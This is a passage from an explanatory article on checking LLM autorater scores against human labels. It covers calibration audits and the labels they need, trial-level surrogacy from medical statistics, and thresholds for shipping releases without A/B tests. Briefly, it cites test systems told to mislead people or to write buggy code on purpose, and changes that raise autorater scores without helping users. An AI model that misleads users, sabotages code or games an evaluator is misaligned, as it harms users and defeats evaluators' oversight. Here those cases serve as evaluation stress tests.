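| Adjusted by the average error on labeled outputs | 93% to 99% |

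The headline figure of about 95% comes from the last row. That method adds a correction from labeled outputs, as PPI does, and its proof assumes that those outputs come from the system being evaluated. Without such labels, a developer could expect something closer to the 70% to 89% in the third row, and that range comes from systems for which the calibration held.

With reference labels for 5% of the prompts, or about 250, the calibrated scores ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. Averaged across smaller test sets and other amounts of labeling, they ranked 94% correctly, compared with 91% for raw scores. Four of the ten pairs included the misleading system, which should be easy to rank last. If every method ranked those four correctly, the averages on the other six pairs were about 91% for calibrated scores and 85% for raw ones.

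Landesberg and Narayan estimate that using labels for 5% of the data costs a fourteenth as much as labeling all of it with GPT-5, but this leaves out the audits. Auditing four systems with 50 to 200 labels each would add 200 to 800 labels to the 250 used for calibration. If human raters supply the labels, their time is the main expense, so the total would be about two to four times the cost of the calibration labels alone.

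The audit passed three systems and flagged the misleading one, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the error didn't change the system's rank, so only the score itself was unusable. The audit worked as intended, but this was an easy case. An error that large would usually show up in about 20 labels, and most developers would already suspect a system they had told to mislead people.

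A second experiment used programming problems, with unit tests determining whether each program was correct. GPT-4o mini predicted whether each program would pass. The calibration came from GPT-4o and held for two other versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. It failed for a system that wrote buggy code on purpose and for GPT-4o mini's own programs, whose calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high. An error of 6.5 points is closer to what a developer might see in practice and much harder to detect.

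### How many labels an audit needs

The power of an audit is the probability that it detects an error of a given size. If single errors have a standard deviation of σ, the number of labels needed to detect an average error of δ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ².

The 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. In the running example, errors after conditional calibration have a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.4, so detecting a bias of 5 points takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.05², or about 500 labels.

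| Audit labels | Smallest bias detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 5-point bias | 95% margin for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 14% | ±11 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 24% | ±8 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 42% | ±6 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 80% | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 98% | ±2.5 points |

Passing a small audit is therefore weak evidence that a calibration holds. An audit with 50 labels misses a 5-point bias six times out of seven. If individual errors had the same standard deviation of 0.4, an audit with the recommended 50 to 200 labels would have detected an error like GPT-4o mini's 6.5 points only about 21% to 63% of the time. An audit needs more than 3,000 labels to reliably detect a 2-point bias, which can decide the order of two close models.

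Auditing several models requires more labels for each one. If a developer tests ten models at the 5% significance level and the calibration holds for all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Landesberg and Narayan guarded against this by dividing the 5% level by the four systems they tested. At that stricter level, detecting a 5-point bias takes about 710 labels per model instead of 500.

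The test also accepts the calibration unless the labels show bias, so a developer who collects fewer labels is more likely to pass. It would be safer to require evidence that the bias is small, for example by accepting the calibration only if a 90% interval for the bias lies within 5 points of zero. If the true bias is zero, an audit needs about 550 labels to meet this standard 80% of the time. An audit with 100 labels can never meet it, because the interval is wider than the permitted range.

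By then, the audit has used up most of the labels that the calibration was meant to save. 500 labels on the new model, combined with autorater scores, can estimate its true score to within about 3.5 points without any calibration from older models. An audit does catch changes in sensitivity and specificity that cancel in Fiedler's ΔJ diagnostic, because it measures the error in the score itself. But any audit requires new human annotation, so a developer who relies on one is no longer estimating quality from autorater scores alone.

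Small audits are still useful for catching gross failures, and their results become more informative as they accumulate. Suppose a developer has precisely measured the calibration's bias on ten past models and found a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the next model resembles those ten, the calibration's bias on it should lie within about 7 points of zero 95% of the time. Calculating this range requires no labels on the new model.

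### Trial-level surrogacy

Medical statisticians also use past experience to judge surrogates. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* distinguishes two ways a surrogate can be informative. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate measurements have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Only a collection of trials can establish trial-level agreement. Individual-level agreement isn't enough, because a treatment might relieve a symptom without affecting the disease.

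For an autorater, each past release is a trial. The developer records how much the release changed the autorater's score and how much it changed the real outcome, such as human ratings or the share of customers whose problems were solved, then checks how well the changes in score predicted the changes in outcome. High agreement between the autorater and people on single outputs doesn't show that the autorater predicts these changes well.

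*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to software releases at companies such as Spotify, where Schultzberg works. The paper proves that neither trial-level surrogacy nor Prentice's criterion implies the other. In one constructed example, every release raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome only through the score, as Prentice requires. But higher scores lead to better outcomes in half the releases and worse ones in the other half, so the change in score doesn't predict whether a release helped. In another example, the average change in outcome always equals the average change in score, yet Prentice's criterion fails within every release.

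The usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is R², the share of the variation in outcome changes that the score changes explain. Measurement noise distorts R². In Schultzberg's main example, noise in the two measurements lowers it from a true value of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. Subtracting the known noise variances largely removes this distortion.

Noise can also make a worthless surrogate look good. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or on deaths. A standard regression still found a significant relationship between the two in 94% of the sets, because both were measured in the same people, and a group that happened to have fewer late-stage cancers also had fewer deaths. This can also happen when people and an autorater score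 the same outputs, because an easy set of prompts raises both scores. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the two measurement errors raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.98, even after the noise correction. This is less likely when people and the autorater score separate samples of outputs.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer can't decide what to do with a particular release from R² alone. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a perfect R² of 1 is impossible in practice and that it isn't clear what lower value would be good enough. The statisticians Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse therefore proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets us predict, with a chosen level of confidence, that the real outcome will improve.

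Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, calculated this threshold from 16 breast-cancer trials with 5,324 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the real outcome was overall survival. The correlation between treatment effects on the two was 0.72. A new trial would predict a survival benefit only if the pessimistic end of its confidence interval still showed a reduction of more than 40% in the rate of progression or death. The required reduction ranged from 14% to 55% in subsets of the trials, except that no reduction was large enough in the ten trials that included previously treated patients. A threshold from so few trials depends heavily on which trials are included.

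Schultzberg gives a formula for releases. It assumes that the true changes in score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, and that a release which doesn't improve the outcome is a mistake. The main example is a customer-support agent, with these figures from past releases:

- the autorater's score rose by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between releases;
- the share of customers whose problems were solved rose by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3;
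- R² is 0.6, and the score change for a new release has a standard error of 1 point.

These figures imply that a release with an observed score change of x should change the outcome by

0.05 + 0.093·(x − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216 around that prediction. To keep the chance of a mistake at 10% or less, the predicted change must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. Solving for x gives 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093, or about 2.94 points. The developer can release a change that raises the score by at least this much without a live experiment. By the same calculation, the developer can drop a change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points. Everything in between needs an A/B test, which compares the old and new versions on real users.

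The next table shows how the result depends on R²:

| R² | Threshold for release | Released without a test | Dropped without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes need a live test. The threshold also supports only the claim that a release is an improvement, and it doesn't estimate the new system's quality.

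### How much past data the threshold needs

Schultzberg tried the method on old experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article, 183 of which remained after exclusions. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how often people clicked. R² was 0.023, and the release threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 100, so the method approved none of the headlines and sent all 183 cases to an A/B test.

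Measurement noise was too small to explain the weak relationship. But clarity and clicks are different goals, and a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks. The result shows that the method can avoid approving changes when the score is a poor predictor, but not how well an autorater would do if its instructions matched the outcome.

The paper gives no minimum number of past comparisons, but its simulations suggest that a team needs hundreds. They set a limit of 5% on the share of released changes that fail to improve the outcome, with a true R² of 0.6. The average share was below the limit at every size, but individual sets of past data could still produce an unsafe threshold:

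| Past comparisons | Average share of mistakes | Chance of exceeding the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

Medical studies often work with far fewer comparisons. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* cites a minimum of ten trials for judging trial-level surrogacy, but it had only two and divided them by region into 28 units. Ten comparisons may be enough to see a relationship, but they are too few for a reliable release rule. A team that adjusts prompts every week could collect several hundred comparisons in a few years, while a company that trains two or three major models a year could not.

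The past comparisons must also resemble the next release. Combining different kinds of change can create a relationship between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. In one of Schultzberg's constructions, R² is zero for each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are combined, because one kind tends to improve both the score and the outcome and the other to worsen both. A threshold based on hundreds of prompt adjustments may therefore be useless for a new model. Company records can also mislead if they include only changes that passed an autorater check. In one example with a true R² of 0.6, applying the noise correction to such records gives an R² of 1.

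A developer who uses the threshold also stops collecting evidence for it, because they no longer measure the real outcome of changes that clear it. Schultzberg simulated a team whose changes began to raise the autorater's score without helping users. The share of mistakes among released changes rose to 31%, above the promised limit of 10%. The team detected the problem in 1.7% of runs when it monitored only the changes that still went to an A/B test, and in 96% when it also tested a random 40% of the changes that cleared the threshold.
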